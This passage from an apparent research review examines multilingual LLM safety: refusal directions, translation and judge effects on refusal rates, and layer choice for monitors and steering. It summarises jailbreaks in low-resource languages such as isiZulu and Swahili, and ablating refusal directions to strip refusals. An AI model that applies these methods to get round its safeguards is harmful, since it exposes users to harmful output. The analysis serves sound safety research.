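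They also used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-14B's activations for AdvBench and Alpaca prompts flagged about 74% of these harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers reworded them to remove the typical phrasing of an attack prompt, it flagged almost none.

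These tests used a fixed cut-off, which may have been badly placed even if the classifier ranked the prompts correctly. They also used the last layer, not the middle ones. Still, the results make it doubtful that the English direction from Do-Not-Answer is the same as the one from PolyRefuse. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two in Qwen would take little work and require no translation.

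### Translation and the loss of harm

The disagreement over angles and rankings does not depend on how anyone judged the models' replies, because both measures use labels on the prompts. But the claim that a model detects harm without refusing also requires an accurate refusal rate. Translation errors can distort that rate, because a confused answer to a garbled request may count as a failure to refuse.

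Back-translation scores, the usual check on translation quality, are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 72.4 out of 100 for the harmful Yoruba prompts in PolyRefuse, while Aziz and colleagues reused the same translations and reported 91.8. Aziz and colleagues scored the training prompts as well as the test prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap. The choice of back-translation system or scoring model probably matters more. Neither score measures whether a Yoruba speaker would recognise the requests as harmful.

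Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tried to measure how translation affects attacks on commercial chatbots. They first used Google Translate to translate conversations that had previously led models to give harmful answers. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves. The share of conversations that produced harmful content rose from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu and from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa.

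They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but their English results cast doubt on this. In English, where nothing needed translating, human participants raised the rate from 72.7% to 88.1%, a larger increase than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Much of the gain may therefore come from people adapting to the model's replies. Individual speakers' success rates also ranged from 29% to 79% in isiZulu.

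Their single-message tests give clearer evidence of confusion. Language significantly affected the mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated replies, but not the share of harmful ones. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful prompts in African languages, also separately labels replies as "deflected" if they reflect a misunderstanding of the request or miss the point. Using African languages mainly increased deflection, not harmful answers. Prompts adapted to local culture produced more deflected and more harmful replies than direct translations did, so translated tests may also underestimate the danger.

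### Judges of refusal

Refusal rates can vary widely depending on the judge. Aziz and colleagues repeated their count with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on the same 572 harmful prompts, but they generated their own replies, translated them into English and had WildGuard judge the translations. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused according to each judge. For WildGuard, it counts every reply not labeled as compliance as a refusal.

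| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard, on translations | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 93.0% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Arabic | 79.7% | 80.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Thai | 71.3% | 76.2% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Japanese | 57.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| Korean | 50.5% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 95.6% |

Llama refuses harmful requests in Korean about half as often as in English by one count, and almost equally often by another. Part of the disagreement between the counts probably comes from different definitions of refusal. Aziz and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to count a reply as a non-refusal if it gave any of the requested content, even alongside a refusal.

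In low-resource languages, the choice of judge can also change whether a model seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Qwen's refusal rates in Burmese are 29.5% for harmful requests and 8.4% for harmless ones. With Qwen3Guard, they are 31.8% and 26.8%. In Sinhala, the same change of judge shrinks the difference between the two rates from about 30 percentage points to under 10. Qwen3Guard may be counting confused replies as refusals, which GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to do. That would explain why the refusal rate for harmless requests rises so much.

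The judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems more reliable in the two disputed languages, Swahili and Amharic, than in Burmese. Human annotators agreed with it on 97% of the Swahili replies, 95% of the Amharic ones and 88% of the Burmese ones. Raw agreement can be misleading when refusals are rare. A judge that never reported a refusal would be right about 96% of the time on Qwen's replies to harmful Amharic requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that correct for chance. One such measure, Cohen's κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.93 in Swahili, 0.83 in Amharic and 0.63 in Burmese. However, the annotators saw machine translations beside the original replies, and Aziz and colleagues do not say that the annotators spoke the languages, so translation errors could have misled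 both them and the judge.

Other studies also find larger errors in some low-resource languages:

- In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), language models usually agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of replies when judging compliance and refusal, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo.
- *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared judgements of original replies with judgements of English translations. The two were close in better-resourced languages but differed somewhat in Zulu, possibly because translation lost information.
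- *AfriGuard* (2026) found higher refusal rates in ten African languages with its own judge than with an existing one. The researchers suggest that the existing judge may have cut off long inputs.

Many researchers never check for such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Arabic that did not compare any of its GPT-4 judgements with human ones. The study relied instead on GPT-4's agreement with people on an English benchmark.

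### A comparison that could settle the disagreement

As an easy first step, researchers could change the harmless prompts in both studies. They could recompute Oppong and colleagues' cosines using one set of harmless prompts translated into every language, and Aziz and colleagues' AUC using harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones. If the cosines rose and the AUC fell, the choice of harmless prompts would explain much of the conflict.

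A decisive test would need a new set of prompts. Each harmful request should have a harmless partner with the same format, length and general topic. Native speakers should translate both versions, and other native speakers should confirm that each translation is still harmful or harmless as intended. Swahili and Amharic would be the main languages, with Arabic as a control because models refuse fairly reliably in it.

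The researchers should then run all four tests on the same models, using the same template, token positions and layers:

- **Cosine:** they should compare each language's direction with the English and pooled directions. They should also compare directions from two random halves of the Swahili prompts. If even those two have a low cosine, a low cosine with English may only reflect noise.
- **AUC:** they should measure it on prompts that played no part in computing the direction, and compare it with the AUC of a probe trained in the target language.
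- **Ablation:** Qwen would refuse only about 18 of 400 harmful Amharic requests before any intervention, leaving little to remove. Gemma-2-9B refuses about 73% of them by GPT-4o-mini's count, so it is a better model for this test.
- **Addition:** they should add the direction to both members of each pair, at several strengths, to see whether it restores refusal of the harmful request without blocking the harmless one.

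Native speakers should sort the replies into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and confused replies. The combined results would then help distinguish between the competing explanations.

| AUC of the English direction | AUC of a probe trained in the language | Effect of adding the English direction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model refuses harmful requests but still answers their harmless partners | It detects harm but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal |
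| High | High | The model still answers harmful requests | It detects harm, but a later step towards refusal fails |
| Near 0.5 | High | The model refuses both kinds of request about equally | It represents harm along a different direction from English |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The model refuses both kinds of request about equally | It has little usable information about harm in that language |

Swahili and Amharic may well belong in different rows, because Balani and Panda's English probes kept a usable signal on the harder prompts in Swahili but did little better than chance in Amharic.

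## Which layers share safety features across languages

The layer researchers choose when comparing directions across languages can change the result, as it did for Bashkir in Qwen2.5-14B. One solution would be to use layers roughly in the middle of the network, where work on multilingual models suggests that the model handles all languages in much the same way. But a layer can represent a request and its translation similarly even if the model refuses one and answers the other.

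### From language to meaning and back

A common account divides a multilingual model into three stages. In the early layers, activations group by language, so two unrelated Swahili sentences have more similar activations than a Swahili sentence and its English translation. In the middle layers, activations group by meaning, and translations of the same sentence lie close together. In the late layers, activations group by language again as the model prepares to produce words in a particular language.

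This account comes largely from a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues, who converted the middle-layer activations of Llama-2 models into word predictions. When a model translated from French into Chinese, the predictions from its middle layers were often the English word for the answer, while those from its late layers were in Chinese. The model might be converting everything into English, or it might be using concepts shared by several languages that happen to lie closest to English words. Dumas and colleagues (2025) found evidence for shared concepts. By swapping activations between translation prompts, they could change either the concept a model expressed or the output language without changing the other.

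The layers that languages share don't always decode into English. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the middle layers of LLaDA-8B mostly decoded into Chinese characters, even for English prompts. Refusal steering transferred in both directions between English and Chinese, and the most effective vectors for the two languages came from layers close to each other.

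### Locating the semantic bottleneck

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, turned the three-stage account into a procedure for choosing a layer. They translated a set of requests into several languages and recorded the activations at every layer. At each layer they calculated two silhouette scores, using the same measure that Wang and colleagues applied to harmful and harmless prompts. For the first score, S_meaning, a group consists of one request in all its translations. For the second, S_language, a group consists of all the requests in one language. The "semantic bottleneck" is the layer where meaning has the largest advantage:

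bottleneck = the layer with the highest value of (S_meaning − S_language)

In Llama-3.1-8B, S_meaning rises towards the middle of the network and then falls, while S_language does the opposite. The bottleneck is at layer 14 of 32. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, it lies between 44% and 68% of the way through the network and is deepest in Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 19 of 28. Its position hardly changed when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's translations with those from Google Translate or NLLB, an open translation model.

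The formula always picks a layer, even in a model where language dominates at every layer, so the two scores matter as well as the layer number. Each score is an average over all the languages tested, so several languages that group well by meaning could hide one that doesn't.

### Training at the bottleneck

Yang and colleagues then used this layer for safety training. They first trained a small network, which they call a safety semantic interpreter, to classify requests as harmful or harmless from the model's activations at the bottleneck. The interpreter has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model. They then trained the model to write its replies with the interpreter's output as an additional input, using a version of KTO, which learns from replies individually marked as good or bad. All the training data was in English, Chinese and Korean.

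The table shows attack success rates for the original models, models trained with ordinary KTO, and models trained with LASA. Each figure averages results on two sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench. The last column covers all ten test languages.

| Model | Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 12.0% | 42.5% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 24.7% |
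| Llama-3.1-8B | KTO | 0.5% | 2.0% | 12.0% | 22.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LASA | 0.5% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 6.5% | 12.0% | 39.5% | 71.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KTO | 0.0% | 4.0% | 19.5% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LASA | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 4.1% |

In Llama, ordinary KTO produced most of the improvement, and LASA helped further mainly in Swahili. In Qwen, KTO barely helped in Swahili, while LASA cut the attack success rate there from 71% to 19% without any Swahili training data.

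The result depended partly on the choice of layer. When the researchers attached the interpreter to Llama's final layer, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone. But they compared the bottleneck with only four other layers, two near the input and two near the output. The comparison supports using a middle layer but does not show that layer 14 is better than layer 12 or 16.

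An interpreter trained on three languages can help in Swahili only if the model's activations on Swahili text carry some of the same information about harm. Among Qwen2.5 models, the interpreter was more accurate in Swahili when the model scored higher on a Swahili version of MMLU, a general knowledge test, though the gains were smaller among the highest-scoring models. A curve with three adjustable constants fits this relationship almost perfectly, but the data come from a single model family, so the close fit is not strong evidence for the curve's exact shape. The general pattern is plausible because a model that cannot understand a Swahili request is unlikely to recognise the harm in it.

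It is less clear how the trained models treat harmless requests that sound harmful. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady or rose slightly, but those benchmarks don't test whether a model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones. Yang and colleagues also limited their study to requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Balani and Panda found that English-trained probes did much worse in Swahili when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, and the interpreter could have the same problem.

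### Why shared meaning does not guarantee shared safety

A model can represent a request and its translation similarly and still treat them differently. In the LASA experiments, Llama and Qwen already grouped translations by meaning before the additional training, yet attacks in Swahili succeeded 46–86% of the time, depending on the model and test set, compared with 4–13% in English.

The geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose that a harmful English request and its Swahili translation lie 10 units apart at the bottleneck, while other requests lie 30 units away. The silhouette score for the pair is:

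(30 − 10) / 30 ≈ 0.67

This is strong grouping by meaning. Suppose, as in the worked example from the first section, that the model refuses when the harmfulness score exceeds 2, and that the English request scores 4 and the Swahili one scores 1. The model refuses in English and answers in Swahili. The gap of 3 units along the harmfulness direction contributes only 9 of the 100 units of squared distance between the two activations. If the gap closed, the distance would shrink only from 10 to √91, or about 9.5, and the silhouette score would rise only to 0.68. A measure that uses the whole activation can therefore miss the difference that determines whether the model refuses.

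Later layers could treat the two requests differently even if their harmfulness scores were identical, and plots of Llama's activations suggest that this may happen. In the middle layers, harmful English and Swahili prompts form one cluster and harmless prompts in both languages form another, so the model seems to separate harmful from harmless prompts similarly in both languages. Yet it answered about half of the harmful Swahili requests. This fits the view of Aziz and colleagues that models often detect harm without acting on it, although two-dimensional plots can make clusters look cleaner than they are.

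In Qwen2.5-14B, too, languages may share meaning without sharing a safety direction. Yang and colleagues found the model's bottleneck at layer 29, next to the layer where Ivanova found the English and Bashkir directions almost perpendicular. This comparison is only suggestive, because Yang and colleagues did not test Bashkir and Ivanova's Bashkir direction was probably a poor estimate.

### Breaking activations into features

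A more direct approach is to look for the parts of an activation that relate to safety and check whether different languages use the same ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. For an activation x, the autoencoder calculates:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

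x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The first line converts the activation into h, a long list of feature strengths, with negative values set to zero. The second line uses h to build x̂, an approximation of the original activation. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training keeps most features at zero for any given activation, so each feature tends to respond to something fairly specific, such as fraud or a particular language.

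Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. They used questions about misuses of technology, translated from English, and had language models judge each reply as harmful or harmless. For every layer and language, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best predicted a harmless one. They also selected five features that identified each language.

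They call the first group "harm features", but these features predict what the model will do, not whether the request is harmful. The study is therefore better evidence about refusal than about whether models detect harm.

To compare two languages, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap. For two sets of features A and B, it is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

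J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For two sets of five features, J is 1/9 (about 0.11) if they share one feature and 3/7 (about 0.43) if they share three. Different features can still have similar directions, so the researchers also calculated a decoder similarity. For each feature in one set, they found the highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other set, then averaged the results.

### Where languages share these features

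In the early layers, features barely predicted the replies, and languages shared less than one feature out of five on average (a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.096). The overlap rose sharply in the middle layers. In Gemma, the German and Chinese features that predicted harmless replies reached an average overlap of 0.43.

The features that best predicted the replies were mostly in later layers. In Llama, the strongest harm features were at layer 19 for English and between layers 26 and 31 for the other seven languages. In Qwen and Gemma, both kinds of feature peaked in the last third of the network in every language. So the layers where languages share the most features may not be the ones where features best predict the reply.

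This mismatch holds mainly for Llama and Gemma, although Upadhyaya and Sikdar present it as a general finding. In Qwen, sharing was highest in the late layers, with an overlap of 0.52 between Arabic and Russian harm features and 0.60 between Indonesian and Vietnamese features for harmless replies. Part of the difference may come from how Upadhyaya and Sikdar split each model into thirds, since Yang and colleagues place Qwen's bottleneck at layer 19, on the boundary between the middle and late thirds.

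In the late layers of all three models, English overlapped least with other languages. Its overlap with any other language was at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen. English stood out most in Qwen, where the other languages overlapped much more with each other. It stood out less in Llama, where no pair of languages had a late-layer overlap above 0.081 for harm features.

This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, who removed most refusals in many languages by ablating an English direction in these same three models. Both findings can be right, because a difference in means combines the contributions of all features, including many weak ones, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the top five. English and German could have different top features and still share much of the overall direction. The English direction may also come from a middle layer,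 where the languages share more features.

The method could also partly explain why English is separate. The questions in the other seven languages are translations, which may make those languages look more alike. Small differences in the data could also change which features make the top five. Running the same comparison on two random halves of the English questions would show how much overlap to expect within one language.

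### Safety features that also carry language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that some safety features have directions close to those that identify a language, so changing these features may also change the language of the reply. When they removed the five strongest Hindi harm features from Llama, Qwen and Gemma, harmful replies became less common in all three models. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma's replies stayed in Hindi. This difference was expected from the decoder similarity between the harm features and the Hindi features, which was 0.52 in Llama and 0.54 in Qwen, but only 0.04 in Gemma.

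In another test, the researchers removed the Vietnamese features that predicted harmless replies and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Llama kept writing in Vietnamese, but in Qwen the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The Vietnamese and Chinese harm features had a much higher cosine similarity in Qwen (0.81) than in Llama (0.03). Llama's figure is close to chance, since the nearest of five random directions in its 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.02. Features that are very similar across languages therefore may not transfer cleanly, at least when they also carry information about language.

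Removing the language-related part of the features helped keep the output in Vietnamese but made the intervention less effective. Harmful replies fell by 12.4% in relative terms, compared with 20.4% when that part was left in. Some of the overlap between safety and language may therefore be hard to avoid.

A middle layer seems to offer a better compromise between safety and fluency in at least one case. At layer 18 of Llama, the German features for harmless replies had little in common with the features that identify German. Strengthening the harmless-reply features reduced harmful replies by about 12 percentage points, and 92% of replies remained fully fluent. This result is consistent with the three-stage account, but one language in one model is not enough to establish a general rule.

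### Safety signals in several layers

There may be no single best layer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, measured how much each layer affects safety by making its contribution slightly stronger or weaker. They did this for 2,000 harmful queries in each of 18 languages and counted the safe replies. A layer's sensitivity is the difference between the two counts:

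sensitivity = |safe replies with the layer strengthened − safe replies with it weakened|

In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 had the greatest effect overall across the languages. Other important layers varied by language and included layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. Layer 8 comes well before Yang and colleagues' bottleneck at layer 14. The two methods agree better in Qwen3-8B, where the most sensitive layer is 19 and the bottleneck is 21.

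Sensitivity shows where a change affects safety, but not whether the languages use the same features there. Layer 8 could matter for Arabic and Dutch because of two unrelated features. Changing a layer can also have a large effect on safety because it disrupts the model's understanding of the request, so these figures alone do not identify where a model represents harm.

Li and colleagues also examined which autoencoder features in Llama responded to harmful English requests. Features in layer 3 mainly responded to particular words, those in layer 7 to concrete subjects such as bombs, those in layer 11 to deception and harmful intent, and those in layer 15 to broader categories such as illegal activity. If this progression is typical, a direction from one layer may capture only part of what makes a request harmful.

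The researchers built a filter for training data to test whether several layers work better than one. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the examples look harmless, so the filter removes examples whose activations are closer to those of unsafe examples than to those of safe ones. It combines the layer that matters most across languages with others chosen for each language. Averaged over six tests for each model, the multi-layer filter left 38% as many harmful replies as random selection in Llama-3-8B (compared with 42% for a one-layer filter), 32% in Llama-3.1-8B (32%), 47% in Qwen3-8B (56%) and 41% in Qwen3-32B (52%).

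Using more layers clearly helped in the two Qwen models but helped little or not at all in the two Llama models. Neither the shared layer nor the language-specific layers consistently worked best alone. These results support checking several layers, though a single layer already captures much of the useful signal.

### Weights that support harmful answers

Languages may also share the machinery that produces harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied this by setting selected weights to zero, which is known as pruning. For each weight W, they estimated how much it helped the model produce a harmful answer:

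importance = W × (∂L / ∂W)

Here L is the model's loss on the harmful answer, which is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. A strongly negative importance means that removing the weight should make the answer less likely. The researchers removed weights of this kind, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. The removed weights made up only about 0.0005–0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 of every 8 billion.

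They chose the weights using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in English, and tested the pruned models on a separate set in English and nine other languages. The table shows average harmfulness scores from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (a fully harmful answer). The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

| Model | English: before | English: after | Low-resource: before | Low-resource: after |
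|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.107 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.011 | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.013 | 0.081 | 0.026 |

Harmfulness fell in every language and every model, so weights found with English data also support harmful answers in other languages. It fell by about 85–88% in English. In the low-resource languages, it fell by 93% in Llama, 81% in the smaller Qwen model and 68% in the larger one. The highest remaining score was 0.049, down from 0.131, for Swahili in the larger Qwen model.

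The scores were low even before pruning, and the pruned models refused more requests overall, including some harmless ones. The multilingual results do not distinguish the effect of increased refusal from that of a reduced ability to write harmful answers. English tests suggest that both contribute, because harmfulness also fell sharply when the researchers prevented the pruned models from refusing.

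Orgad and colleagues found that the weights behind refusal are concentrated in a few consecutive layers, while those behind harmful answers are more spread out. A good layer for changing refusal may therefore not be a good place to look for everything that makes a reply harmful.

### Choosing a layer

The measures of safety and shared meaning identify quite different parts of the same model. The table compares them for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The studies may number layers slightly differently, so a one-layer gap could come from the numbering alone.

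| Study | What the researchers looked for | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The greatest effect on safe replies across 18 languages | 8 |
| Aziz and colleagues | The greatest loss of refusal after ablation of a pooled direction | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | The strongest grouping by meaning relative to language | 14 |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | The most sharing of safety features between languages | 11–21 |
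| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | The features that best predict harmful replies | 19 in English, 26–31 in other languages |

A monitor that detects harm in many languages should probably use a middle layer, where representations are most similar across languages. A monitor that predicts whether the model will give a harmful reply in one particular language may do better with a later layer. Steering at an early or middle layer leaves more of the network to turn the change into a refusal, and is less likely to interfere with the output language.

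These are starting points, because the best depth varies between models and evidence on low-resource languages is limited. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested no language comparable to Swahili or Yoruba, and Li and colleagues worked mostly with well-resourced languages. Researchers should therefore try a range of layers in each model and check that steering at the chosen layer does not change the language of the reply.

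## Whether truth directions learned in English work in other languages

Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on its safety training, which is mostly in English. Truth directions are a useful comparison because they depend much less on that training. A model can learn that Lyon is in France from ordinary text in many languages, and the statement stays true in translation. If truth directions also work poorly outside English, uneven safety training is probably not the only reason that refusal and harmfulness directions do.

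Evidence on truth is less direct than evidence on refusal. Several studies show that a classifier can use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones in other languages, but most train a new classifier for each language instead of testing the direction learned in English.

### How a truth direction is built

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label of true or false. One way to find a truth direction is the difference-in-means recipe, with true and false statements in place of harmful and harmless prompts. Another is to train a linear probe, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) do in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*:

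p(true) = σ(w · (x − μ))

Here x is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, σ converts any number into a probability, and w is the truth direction. To test w in another language, researchers project the activations of translated statements onto it and calculate the AUC.

However, the labels can mean different things in different studies. A truth direction in the strict sense separates true statements from false ones. For example, "Colorado shares a border with Wyoming" is true even if a model judges it false. Researchers can test separately whether a model has learned this fact in Polish by asking it, in Polish, whether the statement is true. Studies of hallucination instead label the model's own answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong or if the supplied text does not support it. A classifier trained on these labels may detect the model's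 uncertainty, which is a poor guide to truth when the model repeats a common mistake with high confidence.

### Failures within English

A truth direction can fail on negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this with two directions. The general direction, g, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction, p, does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. "Universal" in the title means that this pattern appears in models of different families and sizes.

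The difference between true and false is therefore roughly g + p for affirmative statements and g − p for negated ones. If g and p are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two differences is:

cos = (‖g‖² − ‖p‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖p‖²)

A direction computed from affirmative statements works on both affirmative and negated statements only when g is longer than p. When the two are equally long, it ranks negated statements no better than chance. When p is longer, the cosine is negative, and the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones.

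Whether a truth probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that such a probe had an AUC near 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10, so it nearly always scored false statements as truer than true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the general truth direction and the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about equal shares of the variation related to truth. In the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe worked on negated statements too.

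Even at a good layer, probes trained on simple statements worked poorly on harder ones. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model did represent some information about their truth. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

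Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found similar limits when they trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used seven English datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well between some general-knowledge datasets but much worse between most other pairs. Training on the other six datasets together did not solve the transfer problem.

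Azizian and colleagues overstate their case when they describe most pairs of probes as nearly orthogonal on the grounds that their cosine similarity is below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and is far above chance. Their transfer results are better evidence than the angles, because the cosine between two probes explained only about a third of the variation in how much performance fell in transfer.

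A multilingual study can easily change the task, the prompt and the language at once. If an English probe fails on Hindi questions, the language may not be the cause. A fair test uses the same statements in both languages and also measures how much the probe's performance falls in English when the task or prompt changes.

### Early multilingual studies

Early multilingual work mostly studied truth alongside other concepts. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) computed difference-in-means directions for seven concepts, including truthfulness, fairness and harmfulness. They covered 16 languages and three model families (Llama-2, Qwen and BLOOMZ), and used Google Translate for the non-English text. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA.

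Each direction was tested on new pairs of opposing texts by counting how often the positive text scored higher than the negative one. Guessing would give 50%. Even the smallest models exceeded 65% in every language known to be in their training data, and BLOOMZ-7B1 exceeded 81% in most of those languages.

They also found that in Llama-2 and Qwen, truth directions from languages with more training text often worked better in a less-resourced language than that language's own direction did. The reverse was less common. Ivanova later found a similar asymmetry for refusal.

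Which languages had unusual directions depended on the training data. English makes up about 90% of Llama-2's training text, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the English directions were unlike those of the other languages. In BLOOMZ-7B1, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages with the least training text. Directions were most similar across languages in the middle layers, as expected from the three-stage picture.

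These results are averages over all seven concepts, so strong transfer for toxicity, for example, could hide weak transfer for truthfulness. Xu and colleagues also steered Llama-2 with English directions, but only for harmfulness. Their study is therefore better evidence for shared value directions in general than for a shared truth direction.

In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) translated 1,496 of Marks and Tegmark's city statements into 15 languages with Google Translate, then trained and tested a separate truth probe in each language. The table shows the accuracy of these probes for two of the five models.

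| Language | Gemma-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 99% |
| French | 99% | 98% |
| Indonesian | 99% | 97% |
| Russian | 93% | 88% |
| Chinese | 76% | 88% |
| Burmese | 81% | 44% |
| Hindi | 76% | 50% |
| Tamil | 70% | 39% |
| Oriya | 54% | 45% |

The gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages is large, but some of these scores are oddly low. Guessing should give about 50%, and chance alone would rarely produce 39% on a test set of around 300 statements. One possible explanation is that the same city appears in both a true statement and a false one. A probe that had memorised each city's label in training would get the matching test statement wrong. If so, the scores would still suggest that the probe found no usable truth signal in Tamil, but they would exaggerate how badly it did.

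The prompt may also have lowered the scores, because it used the words "Positive or Negative" for judging whether each statement was true, which is unclear even before machine translation. Scores were lower for Chinese than for Indonesian in both models, even though far more Chinese text is available, so the amount of training text cannot be the only factor.

Li, Zhao and colleagues then compared each language's probe vector with the English one. They report that the vectors for well-resourced languages were fairly similar to the English vector, while those for low-resource languages had low similarity to it at every layer. The English direction could still work in Tamil, because the Tamil vector may be a poor estimate, like Ivanova's Bashkir direction. Applying the English probe to Tamil statements would have been a better test.

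### Claims that models judge correctly only in English

A model may misjudge a claim in Arabic because it lacks the information in Arabic, or because it has the information but doesn't use it. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tried to measure how much each cause contributes. They tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

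They asked each model, in the language of the claim, to reply with TRUE or FALSE. The verdict score measured how much more likely the model was to give TRUE than FALSE as the next word. They also trained a probe in each language on half the claims and tested it on the other half.

The verdict scores had an average AUC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-3B, whose AUC fell from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. Yet a probe trained on Arabic activations from the same model reached 0.871, so the activations carried information that the verdict did not reflect.

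Ahmad and colleagues split the gap between English and the other languages into two parts:

gap = (English probe − other probe) + [(other probe − other verdict) − (English probe − English verdict)]

Every term is an AUC. The part before the plus sign measures how much less information the probe finds outside English. The part in square brackets measures how much more of that information is missing from the verdict outside English. The paper calls this loss a read-out failure. The table applies this formula to each model's results, so small differences come from rounding.

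| Model | Total gap | Less information | Extra read-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Llama-70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |
| Average | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

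On average, read-out failure explains almost half of the gap, but most of that share comes from the two smallest models. In DeepSeek-67B, the verdict loses less outside English than in English. The idea that a model represents the answer without using it fits Llama-3B well but hardly fits Llama-70B.

The probes' accuracy may also exaggerate how well the models distinguish true claims from false ones. All 1,500 claims come from 18 sentence templates, and two thirds concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The researchers describe the claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but all 18 templates are encyclopedic. A probe trained on 750 labelled examples of such similar claims could learn which names tend to appear in the false ones. The models' own verdicts may make them look worse at this task than they are, because they had to answer with the English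 words TRUE and FALSE even when the rest of the prompt was in Arabic.

### Rotating activations towards English

Ahmad and colleagues also tried to repair the verdicts with a method called RoSh, short for rotation–shift alignment. It changes an activation x in language L as follows:

x′ = (x − μ_L) R + μ_E

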